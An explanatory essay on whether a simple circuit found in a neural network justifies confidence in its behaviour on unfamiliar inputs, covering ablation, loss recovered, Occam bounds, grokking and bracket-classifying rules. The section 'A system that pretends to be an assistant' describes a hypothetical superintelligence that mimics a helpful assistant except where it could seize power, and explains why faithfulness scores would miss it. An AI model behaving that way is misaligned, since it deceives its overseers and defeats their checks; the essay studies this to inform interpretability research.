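# Does a simple mechanism found in a neural network justify confidence in its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

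## From a mechanism inside a network to a claim about unseen inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a design and a set of examples, and a training algorithm then gradually changes the parameters to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The trained network does the task, often very well, by a procedure that nobody specified and that in most cases nobody knows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets the field a high standard, defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

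That standard is hard to meet because researchers find a mechanism by studying a network on a limited set of inputs, normally familiar ones, meaning those from the same distribution as the training examples. People who rely on the network care at least as much about unfamiliar inputs, which come from some other distribution. One way to learn about these is to test the network on a sample of them and look only at its outputs, an approach that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls behavioural. But no finite set of tests covers every situation. Knowing the mechanism seems more useful, because a procedure, unlike a list of test results, also applies to inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers disagree about how far finding a small, simple mechanism helps predict the network's behaviour on those inputs.

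### How researchers find and check a circuit

Much of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, which successive layers update. It then produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position up to that point and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. Other blocks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

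Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. A short procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something like this, and which parts of it are responsible.

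To find out, they treated the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of that graph proposed to implement a mechanism. The main way to locate one is ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a typical level of activity. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name appears in a given position but removed the information about which name was repeated.

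The researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence, replaced what one head sent along one route with what it sends for a three-name sentence, and measured how far the margin between "Mary" and "John" fell. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The most important of these put most of their weight on "Mary" and copied the name they weighted. The researchers then looked for the heads that influenced these copying heads, and found four that reduced the weight on "John". Another step back, they found heads that detect a repeated token. The finished circuit had 26 heads, and its main groups matched the steps of the short procedure.

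Researchers then check a proposed circuit for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces what the full network does. When the researchers ablated all heads outside the circuit, the margin fell by 0.46, which left 87% of it. Minimality means that every part of the circuit is needed. Completeness means that nothing important is missing, which researchers test by removing the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network and comparing the effects. The circuit scored well on completeness when they removed parts at random, but poorly when they searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the network differ most. Each of these scores is an average over a dataset for the task, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues make explicit in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, and here every sentence in the dataset came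 from the same 15 templates.

### Loss recovered

Researchers often express faithfulness as a share. Take the loss of the full network, the loss when only the circuit is left working, and the loss when the circuit is ablated too. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{ablated loss} - \text{circuit loss}}{\text{ablated loss} - \text{full-model loss}}$$

Suppose the ablated model's loss is 10, the circuit's is 3.3 and the full model's is 3.0. The full model improves on the ablated model by 7.0 and the circuit improves on it by 6.7, so the circuit recovers 6.7/7.0, or about 96%, of the improvement. A ratio of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated model. The ratio can also fall below 0 or above 1. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies the same formula to logit margins and reports a median of 0.95, with individual values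 from 0.53 to 1.25. A value above 1 means that the circuit alone gives the right answer a larger margin than the full model does.

Such a figure depends on the baseline. If the ablated loss in the example were 4 instead of 10, the same circuit with the same shortfall of 0.3 would recover only 70%. The figure is also an average, so a shortfall of 0.3 may come from a slight loss of accuracy on every input, or from a shortfall of 30 on one input in a hundred and none on the rest. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio to grade sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few components. The paper treats the trade-off between this kind of fidelity and sparsity as a necessary but not sufficient test of a sparse autoencoder.

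### Kinds of unfamiliar input

"Unfamiliar" covers several situations, and a known mechanism may help more in some than in others.

Some unfamiliar inputs are longer or deeper versions of familiar ones. For example, a network trained on short strings may later receive much longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that success on longer inputs varies from problem to problem, for reasons that remain unclear. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that, in the settings they analyse, performance carries over when shorter sequences from training can "simulate" what happens inside the network on longer ones. This condition is close to requiring that the same mechanism keep operating.

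Rare cases, by contrast, may appear in the training data, but too seldom to affect the average loss much, and they may become common after deployment. *Contextures* (2025) calls this subpopulation shift, where every input in the new distribution was possible under the old one and only the proportions have changed.

Other unfamiliar inputs are designed to cause failure. Wang and colleagues used the circuit they had found to create such inputs. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence in which Mary "had a good day", which made both names occur twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit,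 given enough effort.

Finally, a network may receive kinds of input that its training data never contained. Statisticians call the set of inputs that a distribution can produce its support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that outside the support of the training distribution, the training data do not determine the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The usual bounds on error then contain a term that nobody can estimate from those data. Any confidence about such inputs therefore requires an additional assumption, which could be a claim about the network's mechanism.

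Real changes often mix these kinds. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) includes a malware task that uses data from 2017 for training and data from 2018 and 2019 as the unfamiliar inputs. Over two years, a rare type of program can become common and new types can appear.

### Three conditions

The step from "we found a simple circuit" to "the network will behave well on inputs it has never met" is really several steps. It goes through only if all of the following hold:

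1. The circuit is what the network computes on familiar inputs.
2. The circuit still determines the output on unfamiliar inputs.
3. The circuit's rule gives the wanted answer on those inputs.

Ablation experiments give evidence about whether the circuit is the network's own computation, although *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the method of ablation. They give much weaker evidence about what determines the output on other inputs. GPT-2 small has 118 attention heads outside the circuit for Mary and John, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout. The explanation leaves out all of this computation, which may add little on the sentences in the dataset and a great deal on others. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation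 between the effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The three-step procedure gives no answer for sentences that repeat both names, because it discards both. Knowing this, the researchers could predict that the model would make errors on such sentences, and it did. Yet it still preferred the right name about three times in four, which the procedure does not explain. Wang and colleagues observed that the heads that normally reduce the weight on "John" now also responded to the second "Mary", which could not happen in the sentences they had studied. Knowing the circuit showed them where to look for errors, but not how many to expect.

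### Predictable behaviour and good behaviour

If the circuit is the network's own computation and still determines the output on unfamiliar inputs, then anyone who has described its rule correctly can predict what the network will do. Whether the network will do what its developers want depends on whether the circuit's rule agrees with the intended rule, the one they want the network to follow on all inputs. If the circuit's rule is wrong, understanding it well justifies confidence in predictions of the network's behaviour but not confidence that the network will behave as intended.

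Two rules for classifying strings of brackets show the difference precisely. Li and colleagues write o(j) and c(j) for the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Equal-Count accepts the string if the totals match, o(n) = c(n). Nested also requires that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested |
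|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accept | reject |

Every string that Nested accepts, Equal-Count accepts too, so the rules differ only on strings with equal totals in a bad order. Of all the strings of 20 brackets with ten of each kind, ten in eleven are of this kind. But a training set can leave them out, as Li and colleagues' did by design: half of its million strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither. A network can be right every time on such data by following either rule, so no test on familiar inputs will show which one it follows. In experiments with this pair of rules, including those in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), some networks learned one rule and some the other.

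Now suppose that the developers want Nested, and that researchers find a small, simple circuit in the network that counts brackets, compares the totals and determines the output on every string. The researchers can then predict with confidence that the network will wrongly accept `))((`. This prediction is useful because they can warn users, correct the training data or refuse to deploy the network. But they cannot cite the circuit's simplicity as a reason to trust the network. If the developers had wanted equal totals instead, the same circuit and evidence would have been a reason to trust it. The researchers cannot learn which rule the developers wanted by examining the network alone.

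There are three competing views on how strong a piece of evidence a simple mechanism is. The first is that a short procedure that accounts for most of a network's performance is unlikely to do so by accident, so it will probably keep working on new inputs. The second is that a network that succeeds on familiar inputs could still behave in many different ways on others, and simplicity does not single out the desired behaviour. The third is that confidence is justified only if we know which rule the circuit follows and have a limit on how much the rest of the network can change the output.

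## The case for confidence: Occam's razor and description length

The view that a short, successful procedure will probably keep working is an application of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. This is a rule of thumb in everyday use, but in statistics and information theory we can measure simplicity in bits and prove a guarantee about how a short rule that fits many examples will perform on unseen ones. Because the guarantee is a theorem, we can check exactly what it assumes.

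### Two-part codes

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts with a sequence of 10,000 binary digits that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print the whole sequence, whereas the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so Grünwald treats learning as a form of compression.

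The statistician Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a method for choosing between hypotheses, in a series of papers that began in 1978. In its earliest form, the method picks the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data D to someone who already has H. Statisticians call this a two-part code. A complicated hypothesis lengthens the first part, and one that fits badly lengthens the second because the description has to correct its errors.

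Listing a label of 0 or 1 for each of 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 bits, assuming only the labels need describing. With a 200-bit rule that gives every label correctly, the second part of the description is empty and the total is 200 bits. If the rule gets 100 labels wrong, stating how many errors there are and where they occur takes about 820 more bits, which brings the total to about 1,020. A 1,500-bit rule with no errors would still give a longer description, so the method would select the 200-bit rule despite its errors.

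A large saving in description length is strong evidence that a rule doesn't fit the labels by luck. There are fewer than $2^{201}$ rules of at most 200 bits. If coin tosses had decided the 10,000 labels, each rule would have a $2^{-10{,}000}$ chance of matching them all, so the chance that any of these rules matches is below $2^{201} \times 2^{-10{,}000} = 2^{-9{,}799}$. This bound holds even if a researcher or a training algorithm tries every such rule and keeps the best. For rules of up to 9,990 bits, the same calculation gives a much weaker upper bound of 1 in 512, because many more rules could fit the labels by luck.

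### The Occam bound

Ruling out luck shows that the rule and the labels have some real connection. A further result turns this into a limit on future errors. Suppose that n examples are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose also that, before looking at them, we fix a code for writing down rules in which no rule's description is the beginning of another's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that makes no errors on the n examples satisfies

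$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where L is the rule's length in bits. For L = 200, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 138.6 + 4.6 = 143.2, and the limit is about 1.4%.

The proof starts with a single rule whose true error rate is above ε. It gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting ε to the right-hand side of the bound makes this limit $\delta \cdot 2^{-L}$. The chance that at least one rule with a true error rate above its bound gets all n examples right is at most the sum of these terms over all rules. In a code of the kind described, the values of $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1, so the total is at most δ. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) gives a version for rules that make some errors on the examples. Under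 that version, the 200-bit rule with 100 mistakes in 10,000 has a true error rate below 4.7%.

The proof assumes familiar inputs when it uses the expression $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Here ε is the rule's error rate on the distribution that supplied the n examples, and the proof works because each example independently tests that rate. The examples do not test the rule's error rate on any other distribution. Newer results share this limitation. For example, the guarantee in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) holds over a joint draw of the training and test data.

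Some confidence is still justified after a mild change of distribution. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, the error rate can grow at most k-fold. With k = 10, the limit in the example rises from 1.4% to about 14%, and from k = 70 upwards it guarantees nothing. For a kind of input that never occurred in training, no finite k exists, and the bound allows the rule to be wrong every time.

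The theorem is also less closely tied to simplicity than its name suggests, although *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) describes bounds of this family as fundamentally an expression of Occam's razor. The proof needs only a set of weights, fixed in advance, that add up to at most 1, and never uses the fact that a short rule is simple. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that a closely related bound holds for any such weighting, whether or not it has anything to do with how the data arose. A researcher could pick one very complicated rule before seeing any data, give it a weight of one half, and get an excellent guarantee if the rule then fitted.

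Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, concludes that learning theory justifies a preference for simple classes of hypotheses, meaning classes that can fit few patterns, but not for simple individual hypotheses. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so a class of short rules is usually small, which is why short rules tend to have good guarantees. But a researcher who describes a mechanism after studying a network can claim the guarantee only by counting bits in a language chosen beforehand, because otherwise they could easily invent a language in which the mechanism takes a single bit.

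### Dependence on the language of description

The choice of language affects which hypothesis counts as simpler, even when nobody chooses the language to favour one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in 1955. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for the emeralds not examined before the date. Goodman argued that which word is simpler depends on the starting vocabulary. If we start with "green" and "blue", the definition of "grue" has to mention a date, which makes it seem more complicated. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (defined like "grue", with the colours swapped) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before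 the date, and bleen otherwise", and would find green more complicated.

The invariance theorem limits how much description length can depend on the choice of language. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Grünwald explains that, for any two general-purpose programming languages, the complexities of the same data differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. One can always write a translator from one language to the other, and the constant is roughly the translator's length. But there is no general limit on how large the constant can be for an awkward pair of languages. Grünwald notes that the theorem therefore has little to offer for small samples, where the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

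More data solves the problem for familiar inputs. Suppose a change of language makes the 200-bit rule 1,000 bits longer. With 10,000 examples, the Occam bound rises from 1.4% to 8.4%, but with a million examples it is less than 0.1% even in the worse language. More data of the same kind does not help with Goodman's example. If familiar inputs are those before the date and unfamiliar inputs are those after it, green and grue fit every familiar input equally well, so L(D | H) is the same for both however large the dataset becomes. Only L(H), which depends on the language, can separate them.

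Grünwald defends Occam's razor as a strategy for small samples and rejects the idea that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The strategy works because a simple model's fit to the observed data is a reliable guide to its fit to future data "coming from the same source", so his defence does not cover unfamiliar inputs, nor does he intend it to. A sequel to Sterkenburg's paper, under the same title, adds that no measure of a single hypothesis's simplicity can stay the same under every harmless redescription of the problem. Sterkenburg (2026) shows that the capacity of a class of hypotheses, meaning how many patterns it can fit, does stay the same, but a mechanism found in one network is a single hypothesis.

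### Do networks learn simple functions?

A defender of the case for confidence can respond that the network's architecture sets the relevant language for measuring simplicity, because it makes some functions easy to represent and others hard, whatever words a researcher uses for them. If the functions that training tends to produce are also simple by a reasonable human measure, then Goodman's alternative vocabulary has little practical importance.

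Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this on a problem small enough to study almost completely. The inputs were the 128 strings of seven binary digits, and a function assigned 0 or 1 to each, so there were $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as $2^{K}$, so the two effects cancel, and random parameters produced functions of each level of complexity about equally often.

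They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit 64 labels perfectly, and picking one of these at random does no better on the remaining inputs than guessing. The networks did far better when the target function was simple. To test whether the preference for simple functions was responsible, the researchers weakened it by starting training from more widely spread parameters. These networks did markedly worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern. The preference also has to be strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. In the weakened networks, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the complex functions were so numerous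 that together they were more probable.

The poor results on complex targets raise a standard objection. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible target functions, every learning method does equally badly on inputs outside the training set. A preference for simplicity can therefore help only if real targets are simple more often than they would be by chance. Mingard and colleagues accept this, and attribute the success of neural networks to the match between their preference for simplicity and the structure of real data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the same point in terms of description length. Every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length and therefore favours simplicity in some language, so the question is whether that language suits the problem.

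The no-free-lunch theorems are a weak objection to the case for confidence on familiar inputs. The Occam bound holds for every distribution and does not assume that the truth is simple. If the labels were random, the bound would still hold, but it would be useless because no short rule would fit them. Finding a 200-bit rule that fits 10,000 labels is therefore very strong evidence that the labels are not random. The objection is much stronger for inputs of a kind that never occurred in training, because the structure in the familiar data could be real and still not extend to them.

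All the test inputs in these experiments came from the same pool or dataset as the training inputs, which is one reason for caution. Another is that the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity most often settled on a function simpler than the target. Such a preference can therefore cause errors as well as prevent those that come from needless complexity.

### Modular addition and circuit efficiency

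The classic example in the case for confidence is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. It was trained to do modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the others, as a network would if it had stored the answers in a table. Much later in training, it began to get the other pairs right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

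Inside the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found a trigonometric procedure. The network represents a and b as angles, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and combines them to obtain the angle for a + b. It then gives each possible answer c a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where k runs over the frequencies and the α's are positive weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer may come close at one frequency, but it does not come equally close at all of them, so the right answer gets the highest total.

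Storing the answers to the roughly 3,830 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits, while the formula fits on one line. The formula also explains why the network succeeded on pairs it had never seen, and anyone can use school trigonometry to check that it is correct for every pair. People who argue for confidence hope to find this kind of understanding in larger networks. But the unseen pairs were a random selection from the same table as the training pairs, and that table contains every sum the network can represent. The example therefore demonstrates generalisation to new inputs of a familiar kind very well, but it could not have tested unfamiliar ones.

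Why did training replace the table with the formula? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the cause is weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large parameters:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ is the list of all parameters, ‖θ‖ is its norm, or overall size, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by raising the logits of the right answers, which makes it more confident. This normally takes larger parameters, which the penalty discourages. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. When two circuits both fit the training data, training gradually shifts parameter norm from the less efficient one to the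 more efficient one. A memorising circuit is quick to learn, but it has to store something for every example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while a circuit that computes the answer stays the same size.

The two circuits should then be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and from this Varma and colleagues predicted two effects that they had not seen reported before. If a network that has already grokked continues training on a dataset well below the critical size, it should go back to memorising and lose its accuracy on other inputs. Near the critical size, both circuits should end up contributing to the output, so accuracy on other inputs should improve late and only partially. Experiments confirmed both effects, with one network levelling off at 83% accuracy on the test set. Because the predictions were made before the results were known, their success is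 much better evidence for the explanation than if it had been fitted afterwards.

By the same theory, training favours memorising over the general circuit when there is too little data, because memorising is then more efficient. The theory also explains why training can favour a rule over a memorised table, but the hard cases on unfamiliar inputs involve two rules. Equal-Count and Nested, the two rules for strings of brackets, both fit any amount of training data that contains no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. Neither becomes less efficient as such data accumulates. Weight decay will tend to favour whichever rule the network can implement more efficiently, which need not be the one the developers want.

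### Does gradient descent prefer general circuits?

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, might also favour general circuits more directly. *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits* (Pope, 2022) suggests that it does so because general circuits receive more reinforcement. For example, a network might memorise two examples with two separate circuits or with one circuit that handles both. Training strengthens each separate circuit only when its own example comes up, and training on everything else slowly degrades it. Both examples strengthen the shared circuit. In this account, small circuits merge into larger ones over time, until the only way to cover more examples with one circuit is to compute the pattern behind them.

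Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the paper on circuit efficiency, objected in the comments. Pope had cited as support for the hypothesis its prediction that weight decay and randomness in training help. Shah replied that his own account predicts the same if it also assumes that both favour general circuits. On his account, a memorising function is too complicated for the network to become fully confident in it, so the network's weights drift until they reach the general function, which is simpler and allows more confidence. He also argued that Pope's explanation is too broad. Gradual merging may well be how most networks learn, but most networks improve smoothly and do not show grokking, so grokking needs an explanation that does not apply to every network. Shah suggested that it occurs in tasks with only two solutions, the memorised table and the true rule, with no intermediate solutions to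 merge.

The discussion did not settle the matter. Shah conceded that his account did not fit the fact that error on the held-out examples began to fall well before loss on the training examples did. Several quick experiments with faster learning rates gave conflicting results, which he came to see as somewhat against his view. Pope had presented the idea as probably true but not confirmed by experiment.

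Even if Pope is right, the hypothesis gives less reason for confidence on unfamiliar inputs than its name suggests. Pope defines a circuit's generality as the number of training examples it gets right, and says that this is different from its chance of working on other data. Equal-Count and Nested are equally general by that definition, because both get every training string right.

### A simple function and a simple account

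Researchers who report a simple mechanism may mean that the network has learned a simple function or that they have found a simple account of the network. Occam's razor supports different conclusions in the two cases.

Listing which 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads belong to the circuit for Mary and John takes only about 95 bits, but those heads contain about five million parameters, and the list does not specify what any of them computes. The three-step procedure for choosing the name is a short description of a function, so the Occam bound could apply to it. However, the network's answers to sentences that repeat both names showed that it does not compute exactly that function. The bound limits the procedure's error rate, and the network's error rate can exceed the procedure's by as much as the rate at which the two disagree. For example, if a procedure is wrong on at most 1.4% of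 familiar inputs and disagrees with the network on 1% of them, the network is wrong on at most 2.4%. The procedure's error rate and the rate of disagreement may both be different on unfamiliar inputs.

How simple a mechanism is also depends on what a researcher counts. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish parsimony by components (having few parts) from parsimony by constraints (being able to fit few patterns). Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. Conversely, Sterkenburg's example of a family of sine curves has only one adjustable parameter but can fit any finite set of labels if the curve oscillates fast enough. The Occam bound rewards parsimony by constraints. A diagram with few boxes has few components, but if each box can stand for almost any computation, the diagram rules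 out very little.

Some recent work therefore applies description length to the accounts themselves. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, reuse the two-part code with the network's behaviour M in the place of the data and the explanation E in the place of the hypothesis:

$$L(M) = L(E) + L(M \mid E)$$

The first term measures the explanation's complexity. The second measures its lack of faithfulness, as the number of bits needed to make the explanation match the network. In ordinary statistics the data contain noise, so some misfit is acceptable and the method minimises the sum of the two terms. A network contains no noise, since researchers can inspect every parameter, so Gauderis and colleagues first set a required level of faithfulness and then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. They also require the explanation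 to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, which prevents a researcher from describing a part merely as "a mathematical function".

One approach divides complexity into how much description the network's parts and wiring need, which anyone can compute, and how much explanation is needed to relate those parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader. Rewriting a network in a more compact form improves the explanation only if it reduces the first amount by at least as much as it increases the second. Without this condition, a compact description that nobody understands could count as a better explanation.

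In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) show why the field needs such a standard. Two teams studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, although each explanation seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity that could help choose between explanations. These are the number of entities, the description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. The measures can rank the same explanations differently. For sparse autoencoders, switching from counting active components to counting bits solved several practical problems, including how many components to use. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a formal guarantee about the network's accuracy, favour simpler explanations in another way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider how to define simplicity for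 explanations an open question.

None of these measures makes an explanation reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Gauderis and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a chosen set of data, so a short explanation can be faithful on familiar inputs but fail elsewhere. In an extended abstract on creative systems, they state that explanations of such systems must be faithful out of distribution, because creativity depends on going beyond the examples that inspired it. Compressing an explanation does not by itself meet this requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a separate term, fruitfulness, for an explanation's success on data that were not available when someone devised it, and they judge that circuit analysis gives fruitfulness little consideration.

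### What the argument needs for unfamiliar inputs

The best way to extend the argument to unfamiliar inputs is to consider how much exceptions lengthen a rule. A short rule usually applies to every input, including kinds nobody has tried. To behave differently on one of those kinds, a network would have to follow a longer rule of the form "do this, except in such cases, where you do that". If we give a rule of length L a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, a particular exception that adds 50 bits makes the longer rule about 10¹⁵ times less probable. Training also favours the shorter rule, since an exception takes parameters, and weight decay shrinks parameters that don't lower the loss on familiar inputs.

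This is a serious reason to expect a simple rule to continue to hold, but it is weaker than the figure suggests. Many exceptions are possible, and their probabilities add up. If it takes c bits to indicate that an exception follows, all the exceptions together can have up to $2^{-c}$ times the probability of the plain rule. That is about a millionth if c is 20 and a half if c is 1, and the value of c depends on the description language. A network can also behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs without any purpose-built exception, because computation that is useful on familiar inputs also runs on unfamiliar ones.

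So the Occam bound does not establish two of the earlier conditions: that the simple rule still determines the output on unfamiliar inputs, and that it gives the wanted answers there. Simplicity can even be a reason to doubt the second condition. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that stop working when the distribution changes.

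A preference for simplicity can also select the wrong bracket rule. In ordinary notation, Equal-Count is shorter than Nested, because Nested has the same condition plus another. When both rules fit the training data, a preference for short descriptions selects Equal-Count, even if the developers want properly nested brackets. They can rely on the preference only if they have an independent reason to think that the intended rule is the shortest one that fits the familiar inputs.

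## The case against: what success on familiar inputs leaves open

The Occam bound applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples, so sceptics can accept it. They object that a network can follow a simple rule on every familiar input and do something quite different on unfamiliar ones, and that no score computed on familiar inputs would reveal this.

### A system that pretends to be an assistant

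Vojta Kovařík, a researcher in AI alignment and game theory, raised the objection in an online post with a thought experiment. In it, a superintelligence, X, has goals that conflict with ours but behaves exactly like a helpful assistant, A, except in situations where it could take over the world. A researcher who proposes the explanation "X is behaving as A" will find that it explains 100% of the loss, but using X would still be fatal.

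Let S be the set of situations in which X could seize power, and let T(x) be whatever it does in them. Then

$$X(x) = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } x \notin S \\ T(x) & \text{if } x \in S \end{cases}$$

Loss recovered depends on X only through X's average loss on familiar inputs. If no situation in S occurs among these inputs, X and A have the same average loss, and loss recovered is exactly 1. This is true whatever T is, so a system that switches itself off when it could seize power gets the same score as one that seizes it.

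Kovařík concluded that an explanation would have to account for all of the loss on all possible inputs, because nobody can tell in advance which inputs will matter. He allowed one exception, which is to discard the network and use the explanation instead. That is easy for modular addition, where a one-line program can replace the transformer, but nobody has an explanation of a large language model that could replace it.

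A circuit supported only by its faithfulness score has the same weakness as "X is behaving as A", although a defender could object that this statement describes only behaviour, not a mechanism, and so is not the kind of explanation circuit researchers look for. Suppose X contains a component that checks whether a takeover is possible. On familiar inputs the answer is always no. If researchers replace the component's activity with its average over those inputs, the answer is still no and the loss does not change. They would therefore leave the component out of the circuit, as the usual test of minimality requires.

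### How far a small disagreement can grow

X matches its explanation perfectly on familiar inputs. Real explanations usually disagree with the network on some share of them, e. Write P(x) for the probability of an input under the familiar distribution, Q(x) for its probability under a new one, and D for the set of inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree. If w is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), then

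$$Q(D) = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x) \;\le\; w \sum_{x \in D} P(x) = w e$$

The reasoning that limited the growth of a rule's error rate in the case for confidence also limits how often a network and an account of it can disagree. With e = 1%, they can disagree on up to half of the new inputs if the ratio is 50, and on all of them if it is 100. As before, there is no bound for inputs that never occur under the familiar distribution.

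Small changes in the probability of each token can produce a ratio of 100 for a long input, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more probable under the new distribution, the whole text is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as probable.

More testing on familiar inputs helps only in proportion to the number of inputs tested. If researchers compare the explanation with the network on 10,000 random familiar inputs and find no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that e, the rate of disagreement on familiar inputs, is below about 0.03%. But if the inputs that produce disagreement were about 3,300 times more common in the unfamiliar setting, the explanation and the network could still disagree on every input there.

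A more forgiving bound uses a kind of average of the ratios instead of the largest one. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² over familiar inputs, and

$$Q(D) \le e + \sqrt{\chi^2\, e\,(1-e)}$$

With e = 1%, a divergence of 1 limits disagreement to about 11%, even if a few rare inputs have become hundreds of times as common. A divergence of 99 allows disagreement on every input, and a kind of input that never occurred before makes the divergence infinite. *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies* describes a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses the same quantity for a related problem. The theorem limits the gap between the reward a system is trained on and the reward people really want, provided the two are correlated under the old behaviour and the new behaviour has not diverged too far from it. Kwa considers this "still pretty restrictive" in practice,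 because the new behaviour cannot make any state exponentially more likely than before.

### Average loss as a measure of understanding

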